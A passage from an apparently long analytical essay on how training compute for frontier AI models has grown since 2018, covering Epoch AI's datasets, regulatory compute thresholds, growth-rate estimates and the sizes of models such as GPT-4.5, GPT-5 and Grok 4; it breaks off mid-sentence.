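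Missing figures can also create an apparent trend. The AI Index reports that published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years. Stanford HAI adds that actual counts have probably grown more than this suggests, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose them for several of their largest models. It also cautions that the higher compute reported for US models than for Chinese ones is hard to substantiate, because the US figures do not come from the developers.

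### Charts that share a source

The AI Index, probably the most quoted survey of the field, uses Epoch AI's data for its charts of notable models and their training compute. Epoch AI also lists the AI Index among the clients that commissioned analysis from it in 2025. Our World in Data, another popular source of charts, credits Epoch AI for its training compute figures. Agreement among the three doesn't independently confirm the growth, because they all use the same estimates. Independent evidence has to come from sources such as a developer's own disclosure or OpenAI's 2018 study, which made its own estimates but covers only the years up to then.

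Charts that reuse the data have the same selection effects. Stanford HAI counts 95 notable models from 2025, slightly fewer than from 2024, and says the data are not a census. Its copy of the database dates from 12 February 2026, six weeks after the year ended, so the decline could disappear as staff add late entries. Epoch AI attributes a similar decline since 2021, in notable models with known training compute, mostly to incomplete data. The AI Index also lists 87 of the 95 models as coming from industry and one from academia. Companies do dominate large-scale training, but the rules on cost and users would favour them anyway, and a university model from 2025 has had little time to collect citations.

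### Models above the legal thresholds

Lawmakers use training compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and the database shows how many models such a rule would cover. Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have high-impact capabilities and so counts as posing "systemic risk". Since August 2025, the provider of such a model has had to evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. But a provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

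California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets a threshold ten times higher. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure.

Epoch AI's latest count has 33 publicly announced models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that might be. Epoch reviewed releases from companies with enough chips, then searched leaderboards for models that scored as well as those known to be above the threshold. Only nine of the 33 models have estimates labelled "high-precision". Ten are labelled "speculative", and eight of those have no figure. OpenAI's video generator Sora, for example, is on the list because people preferred its results to those of Meta's Movie Gen and because OpenAI had more computing resources. The list puts Movie Gen slightly below 10²⁵ FLOP,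 but the growth table gives its video model only 1.6 × 10²⁴, which weakens the case for including Sora.

Some models are above a legal threshold in one of Epoch AI's lists and below it in another. GPT-4.5 has 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the list of large models and 2.1 × 10²⁶ in the growth table, so it crosses the US states' threshold only in the growth table. Inflection-2.5 reaches the EU's threshold only in the list of large models, because the growth table doesn't include its raised figure.

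The count is also out of date, because the list ends in mid-2025, before Grok 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, both above 10²⁵ FLOP in the growth table. According to Epoch AI, an average of about two new models a month passed that threshold during 2024. Even at that rate, about 35 more would have passed it between mid-2025 and the end of 2026. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expected between 103 and 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028.

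For the higher line, Epoch AI projected in May 2025 how many notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. It first estimated the largest training run of each future year from spending on chips, their performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then assumed that other models would spread out below the largest one much as they had since 2010, drew the expected number of models from that distribution, and counted those above the line. Three of the inputs differ between its scenarios:

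| Figure for 2030 | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training cluster | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in the year | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP | 61 | 235 | 528 |

The median scenario continues past trends, with the largest run growing 4.6-fold a year. It implies about 50 gigawatts of power for training in 2030, half of what the institute expected all AI data centres to have. The aggressive scenario would need about 700 gigawatts, which the institute calls plausible but unlikely. The institute had already cut the cluster cost in that scenario from $2 trillion to $1 trillion because an earlier version needed even more power.

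The projected count for 2030 depends less on spending than on the number of notable models and how compute is distributed among them, because 10²⁶ FLOP would by then be an ordinary amount for a notable model. That distribution has varied a lot from year to year, and using a different year's distribution can change the projected count by up to a factor of two.

The median scenario had about ten models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026. The growth table lists three by September 2025: Grok 3, GPT-4.5 and Grok 4. Developers may have trained fewer such models than the institute expected, or they may have published too little for anyone to estimate the compute they used. The projection is now hard to test because we can't tell from public data which explanation is right.

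### What a compute threshold leaves out

A fixed threshold covers more models each year as training runs grow. GPT-4, released in March 2023 and trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, was the first model above the EU's threshold. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded it fiftyfold. The list of models above the threshold still includes some, such as Inflection-2 from November 2023, that newer models outperform with less compute.

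Better training methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI cites estimates of a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold reduction a year. At those rates, matching a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP would take between 3.6 × 10²³ and 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP two years later, well below the EU threshold. DeepSeek-R1, also below the threshold, came close to the performance of US models only months older. Stanford HAI reports that Olmo 3.1 Think matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with a small fraction of the training compute.

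A threshold on training compute also does not count the extra computation that reasoning models use to improve their answers. Distillation can transfer abilities from a large model to a small one whose training run stays below the threshold. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were all probably trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training compute also does not depend on how many people use a model or which tools and data they connect it to.

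## How fast has training compute grown since 2018?

Training compute at the frontier has grown about four- to fivefold a year since 2018, slower than the roughly tenfold a year between 2012 and 2018. Published rates vary more than this, mostly because researchers choose different models and starting dates.

### OpenAI's 2018 trend

*AI and compute* covers 15 systems that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail for an estimate. OpenAI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their training compute C:

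log₁₀ C = a + b × t

Here t is the date in years, and 10ᵇ is the yearly growth factor. Most later studies use the same method. The slope of OpenAI's line gives the 3.4-month doubling time quoted earlier. Compute grew more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet in 2012 to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system from Google's AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. If compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown only sevenfold since 2012.

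OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually but thought it could last several more years, because the chips for the largest runs still cost less than $10 million. Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated how long anyone could afford it. Carey used a doubling time of 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI first published, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018). At that rate, compute grows tenfold in just under a year. The price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years, so the cost of the largest project would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

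Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at very roughly $10 million. From there, the largest project would cost $20 billion, about a year's research budget at Amazon or Google, in 3.5 to 4.5 years. It would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, in five to six years. The US had spent about that share of its GDP on the Manhattan Project at its peak. If special chips made computation a thousand times cheaper, the trend could last another three to four years, so Carey's outer limit was about ten years. (A slip in the formula, which confuses years per tenfold increase with tenfold increases per year, makes these periods slightly too long. Correcting it shortens each of them by less than a year.)

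The trend broke long before it reached these limits. In 2018, Greg Brockman of OpenAI told a US House committee that the company expected it to continue for another five years. If it had, a model released in March 2023 would have used nearly 10²⁹ FLOP, about 4,000 times as much as GPT-4, which came out that month. Even Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million to train, according to Epoch AI, about a fortieth of what Carey thought a large company could spend. Carey had noted that growth might stop before reaching the limits, for example if AI research proved less economically useful.

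### Why the 2022 estimate was much lower

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 93 models from the period between AlexNet and February 2022. It found that training compute doubled every 5.7 months (95% interval 4.9 to 6.8), or grew 4.3× a year.

Sevilla and colleagues' result is close to OpenAI's for the years that both studies cover. They found a doubling time of 3.7 months for the 31 models between AlexNet and AlphaZero, a DeepMind game-playing program of December 2017, compared with OpenAI's 3.4 months. The disagreement comes from the period after AlphaZero, and Sevilla and colleagues considered two explanations.

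Training compute doubled every 3.7 months up to 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards, but a single line fitted to the full period gives a doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than either. This is probably because the dataset contains a larger share of small models after 2017, which flattens any single line drawn through the whole period. The line fitted to the earlier years ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, while the line for the later years begins at about 5 × 10¹⁹, twenty times lower, and typical models did not suddenly shrink by that much. A slowdown in a single trend can't be the whole explanation, because the full-period doubling time would then fall between the other two.

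Sevilla and colleagues preferred the other explanation, that a few companies started a separate trend of very large models in late 2015. OpenAI's sample mixed these with ordinary models, so its trend line rose partly because the very large models appeared near the end. Under this explanation, the training compute of the large models doubled every 3.0 months until the end of 2017 (16× per year) and every 8.7 months after that (2.6× per year).

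The evidence for two separate groups is fairly weak. Sevilla and colleagues first picked out the large models by eye, then found a statistical cutoff that reproduced their choice. The cutoff was 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from around the same time. Lower cutoffs hardly changed the growth rate of the large group, but they said they were not confident in the distinction. The slowdown among the largest models is easier to see. They cite an earlier analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who pointed out that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years before.

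### Epoch AI's 2024 study

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, up from 98 in the 2022 paper. It also defined frontier models more simply, as models that ranked in the top ten by training compute when they were released.

| Models | Period (to May 2024) | Growth a year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
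| Notable | from February 2022 | 4.4× | 1.5–11.8 |
| Top ten | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top ten | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top ten language models | from about mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest | from August 2017 | 5.3× | 2.5–10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest | from July 2012 | 4.9× | 3.8–6.1 |
| Meta's largest | from July 2015 | 7.1× | 4.8–10.1 |

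Epoch AI concluded that 4–5× a year was the best summary of recent growth, and recommended it as a starting point for forecasts. The study's intervals come from resampling the models in the database, so they don't account for models missing from it or for estimates that are all wrong in the same direction. The study also labels several of the intervals as 80% in one place and 90% in another.

The choice of ten models makes little difference, since any number from 5 to 20 gives a growth rate between 5.2× and 5.4× since 2010. The definition of a large model matters much more. Using the 2022 paper's definition gives 3.7× for the same period and database. A narrow interval around a growth rate can therefore mislead readers who don't know how the researchers chose the models.

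The trends for individual companies are less certain because each is based on fewer models. Training compute for OpenAI's flagship GPT models grew 10.9× a year, but that estimate is based on five models and has an interval of 4.0× to 62.6×.

### Testing for a change in the trend

To find out whether growth had changed over time, Epoch AI compared four shapes:

- a simple exponential, with one growth rate throughout
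- a kinked exponential, where the rate changes at some date but the line stays connected
- a broken exponential, where the rate changes and the line can also jump up or down
- hyperbolic growth, where the rate itself keeps rising

A more flexible curve always fits past data at least as well as a simpler version of itself, so Epoch AI needed a measure that penalises flexibility. It used the Bayesian information criterion:

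BIC = k × ln n − 2 × ln L

In this formula, k is the number of adjustable quantities in the curve, n is the number of models, and L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted curve. A lower score is better, and statisticians usually treat a difference of more than 10 as strong evidence for the lower-scoring curve. Epoch AI also cross-validated the curves by fitting each one to nine tenths of the models and measuring how well it predicted the rest. It then repeated the comparison on 1,000 random resamples of the data to see how often each shape performed best.

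For all notable models, the simple exponential had the best BIC score. The kinked exponential was 6 points worse but scored best in 42% of the resamples, so Epoch AI could not rule out that growth had accelerated.

The results for the top ten were much clearer. Both curves with a change in growth rate beat the simple exponential in every resample, and the best date for the change was around 2018. Epoch AI's preferred fit puts it in January 2018, with an interval from October 2016 to August 2019. Andrew Lohn's 2023 analysis of the same database, which used only models that came within 10% of the previous record, also found a slowdown after about 2017.

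In the preferred fit, allowing for a slowdown lowers the BIC score by 21 points, but it lowers the cross-validation error only from 0.53 to 0.51. There is good evidence that the rate changed, but knowing about the change helps very little in predicting an individual model's compute.

### The two AlphaGo models

The rate after 2018 depends heavily on AlphaGo Zero and its close relative AlphaGo Master. According to Epoch AI, these were the first two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any model before them. Epoch AI left both out of its preferred fit for the top ten. Its appendix gives the results both ways:

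| Shape of the fit | Recent growth with both models | Recent growth without them |
|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 5.3× | 5.3× |
| Kinked | 3.3× (2.8–4.1) | 4.2× (3.6–4.9) |
| Broken, with a jump | 4.4× (3.7–5.3) | 4.8× (3.8–6.0) |

The two segments of a trend line with a bend in 2018 have to meet at the bend. Two very high points just before it pull the meeting point up, so the line climbs steeply before 2018 and more gently afterwards to reach the models of 2024. Calculating growth between individual models shows how much the starting point matters. Training compute grew only 2.6× a year from AlphaGo Zero, at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, to Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra in December 2023. Starting from ResNeXt-101, an image-recognition model of May 2018 with 8.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, the rate is 4.7× a year.

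A broken line can drop to a lower level after the two AlphaGo models, so they affect its later slope much less. When the data include both models, the broken line has a better BIC score than the kinked one (195 against 201) and a lower cross-validation error, although the study's main text calls the kinked fit, which gives 3.3×, the best. Without the two models, the two shapes score almost the same. The best-scoring shape gives 4.4× with the AlphaGo models and 4.2× without them. The low figure of 3.3× therefore comes from including the outliers and using a curve that fits them badly.

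Epoch AI excluded the two models because they were game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games for training data. That argument was reasonable in 2024 but is weaker now that language models also generate much of their own training text during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also kept other game-playing systems in the data, including DeepMind's AlphaStar, which learned the video game StarCraft II in 2019 with about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

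Epoch AI's current growth table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP and AlphaGo Master at 3.4 × 10²⁰, hundreds of times lower than the earlier figures. The accompanying notes don't explain the change. The new figures may include only the compute used to update the network, not to play the games that generated its training data. With these values, neither model would be an outlier, and ResNeXt-101 would be the largest training run before 2019.

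OpenAI's finding of rapid growth before 2018 still holds without the AlphaGo models, but the growth rate is less exact. The next-largest system for which OpenAI gave a date and a worked calculation is Google's neural translation system of September 2016, at 79 petaflop/s-days. Growth from AlexNet to that system was about 11× a year, but OpenAI had multiplied its calculation for the system by about 32 to account for the production version's larger dataset. Using Google's neural architecture search of November 2016, at 22 petaflop/s-days, as the endpoint instead gives about 7.5× a year.

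Nobody has established why growth slowed around 2018. Epoch AI suggests early deep-learning experiments were small compared with the computing power already available, so researchers could scale up quickly with modest clusters until about 10²² FLOP, when they began to need large dedicated clusters and better chips. Sevilla and colleagues list other possibilities: the chip shortage of 2020–22, the difficulty of splitting a huge model across many chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies never disclosed. The shortage came too late to have started the slowdown, though it may have prolonged it.

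### Why language models grew faster at first

The 9.5× rate for notable language models is about twice the rate for notable models in general. Language models began this period with far less training compute than the largest models. OpenAI's GPT-1, released in June 2018, used 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 500 times less than ResNeXt-101 had used a month earlier. A developer could increase a language model's compute many times over and still use less than other researchers were already using for images or games.

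GPT-3 came out two years after GPT-1 and took about 17,000 times as much compute to train. It was the largest model of its time in any field, so from then on language models could grow only as fast as the frontier. In Epoch AI's fit for the top ten language models, growth slows to 5.0× a year in June 2020, the month after GPT-3 came out, though the interval for that date runs from April 2019 to December 2021. The growth rate also has a wide interval, 3.1× to 7.3×, and a fit that also permits a jump gives 6.7×, so language models may have kept growing somewhat faster than the rest of the frontier for a while.

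Epoch AI started this analysis with the June 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It had only 21 estimates for earlier language models. This starting date also excludes Google's 2016 translation system, which took 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate and was already at the frontier. The catch-up to the frontier therefore describes transformer models better than language systems in general.

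### From BERT to Grok 4

The dates and compute figures below come from Epoch AI's current growth table. BERT was Google's model for analysing text, and PaLM was its largest language model of 2022.

| Model | Developer | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ | probably within a factor of 2 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | probably within a factor of 2 |
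| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | high |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | high |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | low |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | low |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | high |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | low |

The growth table has no confidence labels of its own, so the ratings in the confidence column are based on several kinds of evidence. For BERT and GPT-2, they are based on the accuracy that Sevilla and colleagues expected of most of their estimates. For GPT-3, the evidence is OpenAI's own published calculation. For PaLM, it is the 6ND rule, which gives 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP from 540 billion parameters and 780 billion training tokens. The ratings for GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Llama follow Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, which calls the Llama estimate "high-precision"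 and the other two "low-precision". Epoch AI estimated Gemini Ultra's compute from benchmark scores and what it knew about the hardware.

The figure for Grok 4 depends largely on public statements by xAI, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Epoch AI estimated that training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what it knew about the training of Grok 3, the previous version, and an assumption about how much xAI had scaled it up. At the chip's full 16-bit speed, those hours would yield 8.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so a total of 5 × 10²⁶ implies a utilisation of 57%, above the typical 30–50%. Either xAI ran the chips unusually well, or it did some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, or the estimate of chip-hours or total compute is off. At 40% utilisation, the same hours would give 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

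Even so, the long interval between GPT-3 and Grok 4 makes it possible to estimate the growth rate fairly well. With rounded figures of 3 × 10²³ and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and 5.1 years between the releases:

(5 × 10²⁶ / 3 × 10²³)^(1/5.1) ≈ 4.3

Training compute at the frontier thus grew about 4.3× a year, or 4.0× with the lower figure for Grok 4. If the Grok 4 estimate were three times too high or too low, the rate would change only to 3.4× or 5.3×, because the error is spread over five years.

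The choice of starting model affects the measured growth rate as much as the error in the final model's compute estimate. Growth from BERT to Grok 4 was about 8.5× a year, which is high because BERT was well below the frontier of 2018. GPT-3 is a better starting point for a frontier trend, since it was the largest model when it came out. Growth was also uneven, at only about 3× a year from GPT-3 to PaLM and then over 9× a year from PaLM to GPT-4. A measurement over one or two years could easily have given either result.

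### Predicting GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra from GPT-3

In its 2024 study, Epoch AI checked whether growth of 4–5× a year from GPT-3 would have correctly predicted the training compute of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. It also reported that, using only data from before GPT-3's release, it would have found growth of 3.2× a year for notable models and 6.9× for frontier models. The table adds projections at those two rates.

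| Growth a year from GPT-3 | GPT-4, March 2023 (FLOP) | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2× | 8 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 4× | 1 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 5× | 3 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| 6.9× | 7 × 10²⁵ | 2.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of actual compute | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁵ |

The estimates for GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the projections at 4× and 5×. Epoch AI derived those rates from data that included both models, so the match shows that the trend describes them well but doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them.

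The rates from earlier data are a fairer test, and they also bracket the actual figures. A forecaster using these two rates in mid-2020 would have expected the largest model of December 2023 to use between 1.8 × 10²⁵ and 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifteenfold range. The frontier rate would have seemed the natural choice, but it overestimated Gemini Ultra's compute by a factor of five because it included the rapid growth before 2018.

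### The current headline figures

Epoch AI now gives two main growth rates for training compute, 4.4× a year for notable models since 2010 and 5× a year for frontier language models since 2020. The page with the 4.4× headline also includes a regression on 428 models that gives 4.7× a year, with a 90% interval of 4.3× to 5.2×. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference, but 4.4× lies within that interval.

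Epoch AI gives the 5× figure an interval of 4 to 6, so the two rates may not differ by much. They also cover different models and periods. The rate for notable models tracks the middle of a very mixed group since 2010, including small systems for biology, robotics and other specialised work. The other rate follows only the five largest language models at any time, and it starts after language models had caught up with the frontier.

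In the 2024 study, the training compute of the top ten models grew 5.3× a year from 2010, while that of notable models in general grew 4.1× a year. If both rates held throughout, the ratio between the compute of the largest models and that of the typical notable model grew about 40-fold over that period.

On the dashboard with the 5× figure, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI reports that the training compute trend among the top five language models has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. That rise takes 5.7 years at 5× a year, so a trend line that began in January 2020 would end in about autumn 2025, soon after the release of Grok 4, which is still the largest training run with a public estimate. The 5× rate therefore mostly describes growth up to 2025, and readers can infer little from it about models released since.

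## Did the largest training runs keep growing after GPT-4?

The compute used in the largest known training run grew about 24-fold between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4 in July 2025, or 3.9× a year. But according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Anthropic said in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model, though later models would be much bigger (quoted in Willison, 2025).

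There are only guesses about the size of training runs after Grok 4. The highest would put the largest runs close to the old trend in spring 2026, and the lowest would mean no growth.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Evidence about the hardware favours the higher of Epoch AI's two figures for its training compute, 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over the 6.4 × 10²⁵ inferred from benchmark scores. In its analysis of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. At 40% of the chips' 16-bit peak, the two ends come to:

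40,000 chips × 90 days → 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP

100,000 chips × 165 days → 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Even the smallest cluster, running for the shortest time, would reach the benchmark figure at only 21% utilisation. GPT-4.5 therefore probably took about ten times as much compute as GPT-4.

Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the AI news site Transformer that OpenAI probably considered it worse at coding than Anthropic's much smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet (*Where have the really big AI models gone?*). But GPT-4.5 did at least as well as a model with ten times GPT-4's compute should, according to the blogger tmychow's extrapolation from the scores of Meta's Llama 3 models (*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*). Those models range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and came out within eight months of each other, so differences in technique should be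 small.

Epoch AI's benchmark estimate seems to contradict this, since it equates GPT-4.5's scores with those of a model trained with only three times GPT-4's compute. But Epoch AI uses different reference models, all at least as efficient as Llama 3, and GPT-4.5 looks weaker against that tougher standard. Scaling up pre-training still worked in early 2025, but other ways of improving a model had become cheaper.

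OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Training compute had grown about 160-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and about 70-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. A similar increase over GPT-4 would have put GPT-5 between about 1.5 × 10²⁷ and 3.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but gives no figure for GPT-5.

A hundredfold increase in training compute over GPT-4 by August 2025 would have required growth of 6.8× a year, faster than the frontier trend of 4–5×. On that trend, GPT-5 would have used 6 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. If it used less than GPT-4.5's 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it fell well short of the trend too.

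OpenAI may not have had enough chips for anything larger. Josh You estimated that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. The minimum depends on the number format: finishing in three months at 40% utilisation takes about 160,000 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic and 320,000 in 16-bit. OpenAI would have had to use around half its GPUs for one run, which You called "pretty irresponsible" when the company also needed chips for customers and experiments. Transformer relied heavily on Epoch AI for its account, so the two are not independent sources.

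### Reinforcement learning instead of larger models

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With o1, released in preview that September, OpenAI showed that reinforcement learning on difficult problems could teach a model to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these techniques let developers cut pre-training about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, pre-training falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. The tenfold estimate is based on limited data and varies by benchmark, but even a threefold saving would have made a smaller model attractive.

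According to Epoch AI, lack of time was the main reason OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5. Reinforcement learning needs many trial runs and a large supply of suitable problems, and both the trials and the final run take longer with a bigger model. OpenAI was also under pressure from competitors and had to deliver the long-awaited GPT-5. Epoch AI is inferring this from outside the company, though its explanation fits the order of releases. The explanation concerns only the final training run, since OpenAI's total spending on research and training was rising.

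Few developers have published enough to show how large the early reinforcement-learning runs were. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* collected the available cases in 2025:

| Model | Developer | Reinforcement learning (FLOP) | Compared with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Microsoft | 4 × 10¹⁹ | under 0.01% |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra | Nvidia | 1.5 × 10²³ | under 1% |
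| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 6 × 10²³ | about 20% |

The first two are poor guides to the frontier because both models had already learned from the written-out reasoning of stronger ones. OpenAI published no absolute figures, but at the launch of o3 it showed a chart on which o3 had ten times the training compute of o1, released four months earlier. Epoch AI thinks the chart counts only reinforcement learning compute, because the model at its earliest point used one ten-thousandth of o3's compute and still solved about a quarter of a hard mathematics test, which would be impossible with so little training in total.

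If reinforcement learning compute had grown tenfold every four months from R1's 6 × 10²³ FLOP in January 2025, it would have reached 6 × 10²⁶ a year later, more than Grok 4's entire training. That pace was possible only while reinforcement learning was a small part of the total. A tenfold increase raises a model's total compute by 9% if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of it, but 5.5-fold if it starts at half, and the developer then needs 5.5 times as many chips or as much time. Epoch AI therefore expected reinforcement learning to catch up with the largest training runs by about 2026 and then slow to their rate of growth.

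Reinforcement learning may also yield less than it first appeared to. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used OpenAI's published benchmark results to find that a gain requiring 100 times as much compute when the model answers typically requires 10,000 times as much in reinforcement learning. Developers could manage such increases when they started from very little compute, but they can't manage many more. If Ord is right, much of the later improvement in reasoning models has to come from longer answers, which add nothing to training compute.

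### What Grok 4 shows

Grok 4 is the best-documented attempt to do both pre-training and reinforcement learning at very large scale. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports xAI's statement that it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. Grok 4's launch slides suggested, somewhat ambiguously, that pre-training stayed at the level of Grok 3 while reinforcement learning grew to match it.

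It matters a great deal whether "match" refers to operations or to chip time. Epoch AI's estimate of 246 million H100-hours equals 100,000 chips running for a little over three months. If half of those hours went to reinforcement learning, at the 5–20% utilisation that Denain and Wu assume, the chips would have had to run at 94–109% of their 16-bit peak during pre-training to reach Epoch AI's total of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No training run achieves that. Either xAI did much of the work in 8-bit arithmetic, or reinforcement learning took less than half the time, or the total is too high. If the hours were split evenly, with utilisation of 40% in pre-training and 10% in reinforcement learning, the total would be only 2.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the same as for GPT-4.5.

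The headline number for Grok 4 makes the evidence for growth after GPT-4.5 look stronger than it is. Epoch AI lists Grok 3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If that figure is right, nearly all of the increase since GPT-4 came before February 2025.

The extra compute did not give xAI a clear lead. Transformer reports that testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which probably used much less training compute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University suggested that xAI had tried to compensate for weaker algorithms by spending more money.

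### Were larger models too expensive to serve?

Some independent analysts argue that memory, more than training, limited the size of models. A model is cheapest to run when all its parameters fit in the fast memory of a single group of closely linked chips. Nvidia's standard servers linked eight H100s, with 640 GB in total. If half of that memory is set aside for conversations in progress, the rest holds 320 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or 640 billion at 4 bits. Nvidia's GB200 racks link 72 chips and hold about 14 TB, enough for 7 trillion parameters at 8 bits with half set aside again, but they did not become common until late 2025 and 2026.

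The analysts then work out how large a model the available training compute called for. They assume that a mixture-of-experts model learns best from about 120 tokens per active parameter, and that it has eight parameters in total for each active one. The 6ND rule becomes

C = 6 × N × 120N = 720N²

which can be solved for N, the number of active parameters:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Active parameters | Total parameters |
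|---|---|---|
| 2.1 × 10²⁶ (GPT-4.5) | 0.54 trillion | 4.3 trillion |
| 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) | 0.83 trillion | 6.7 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 1.2 trillion | 9.4 trillion |

These are the recommended sizes under the rule, and neither OpenAI nor xAI has confirmed the actual ones. All three are several times too large for an eight-chip server but would fit in one or two of the new racks. On this account, OpenAI had enough chips to train a model like GPT-4.5 but couldn't offer it cheaply to hundreds of millions of people, so it built GPT-5 on a smaller model.

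DeepSeek-V3 shows that the limit can be exceeded. Its 671 billion parameters do not fit in a server of eight H100s even at 8 bits, so DeepSeek served it by spreading the experts across 40 servers. This works tolerably well for a model with 37 billion active parameters. With ten or twenty times as many, the chips would have to send far more data over the slower links between servers, so the example does not refute the argument as it applies to the largest models.

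A more serious difficulty is that memory limits a model's size but not its training compute. A developer can train a smaller model on more text than the 120-token rule recommends, or use the compute for reinforcement learning. It can also train a very large model and distil it into a smaller one for customers. Epoch AI makes this last point about GPT-5 and doubts that serving costs were the main reason for its size.

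Google's and Amazon's own chips offered larger pools of memory before Nvidia's racks were plentiful. If memory was the main constraint, Google and Anthropic should have moved to larger models before OpenAI did. They may have, but neither company publishes parameter counts. The timing of OpenAI's next model fits the memory explanation. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5* dates OpenAI's return to a new base model to April 2026, and OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* says that it trained GPT-5.5 on GB200 systems in Abilene, Texas. But the racks that made large models cheaper to serve also added a great deal of training capacity, so a shortage of chips would have caused the same delay. Memory probably made large models less attractive in 2024 and 2025, but there is no good evidence that it was the deciding factor.

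### Guesses about the models of 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay on the model's unusually large jump in capability, quotes the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who speculated that Anthropic had used around 10²⁷ FLOP. Greenblatt later lowered the guess to 5 × 10²⁶. Others have arrived at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ for Mythos and its contemporaries. None of these guesses uses information about the training run itself. They start from the chips that Anthropic or OpenAI probably had in late 2025 and assume a share for training, a duration of three months and a utilisation. For example:

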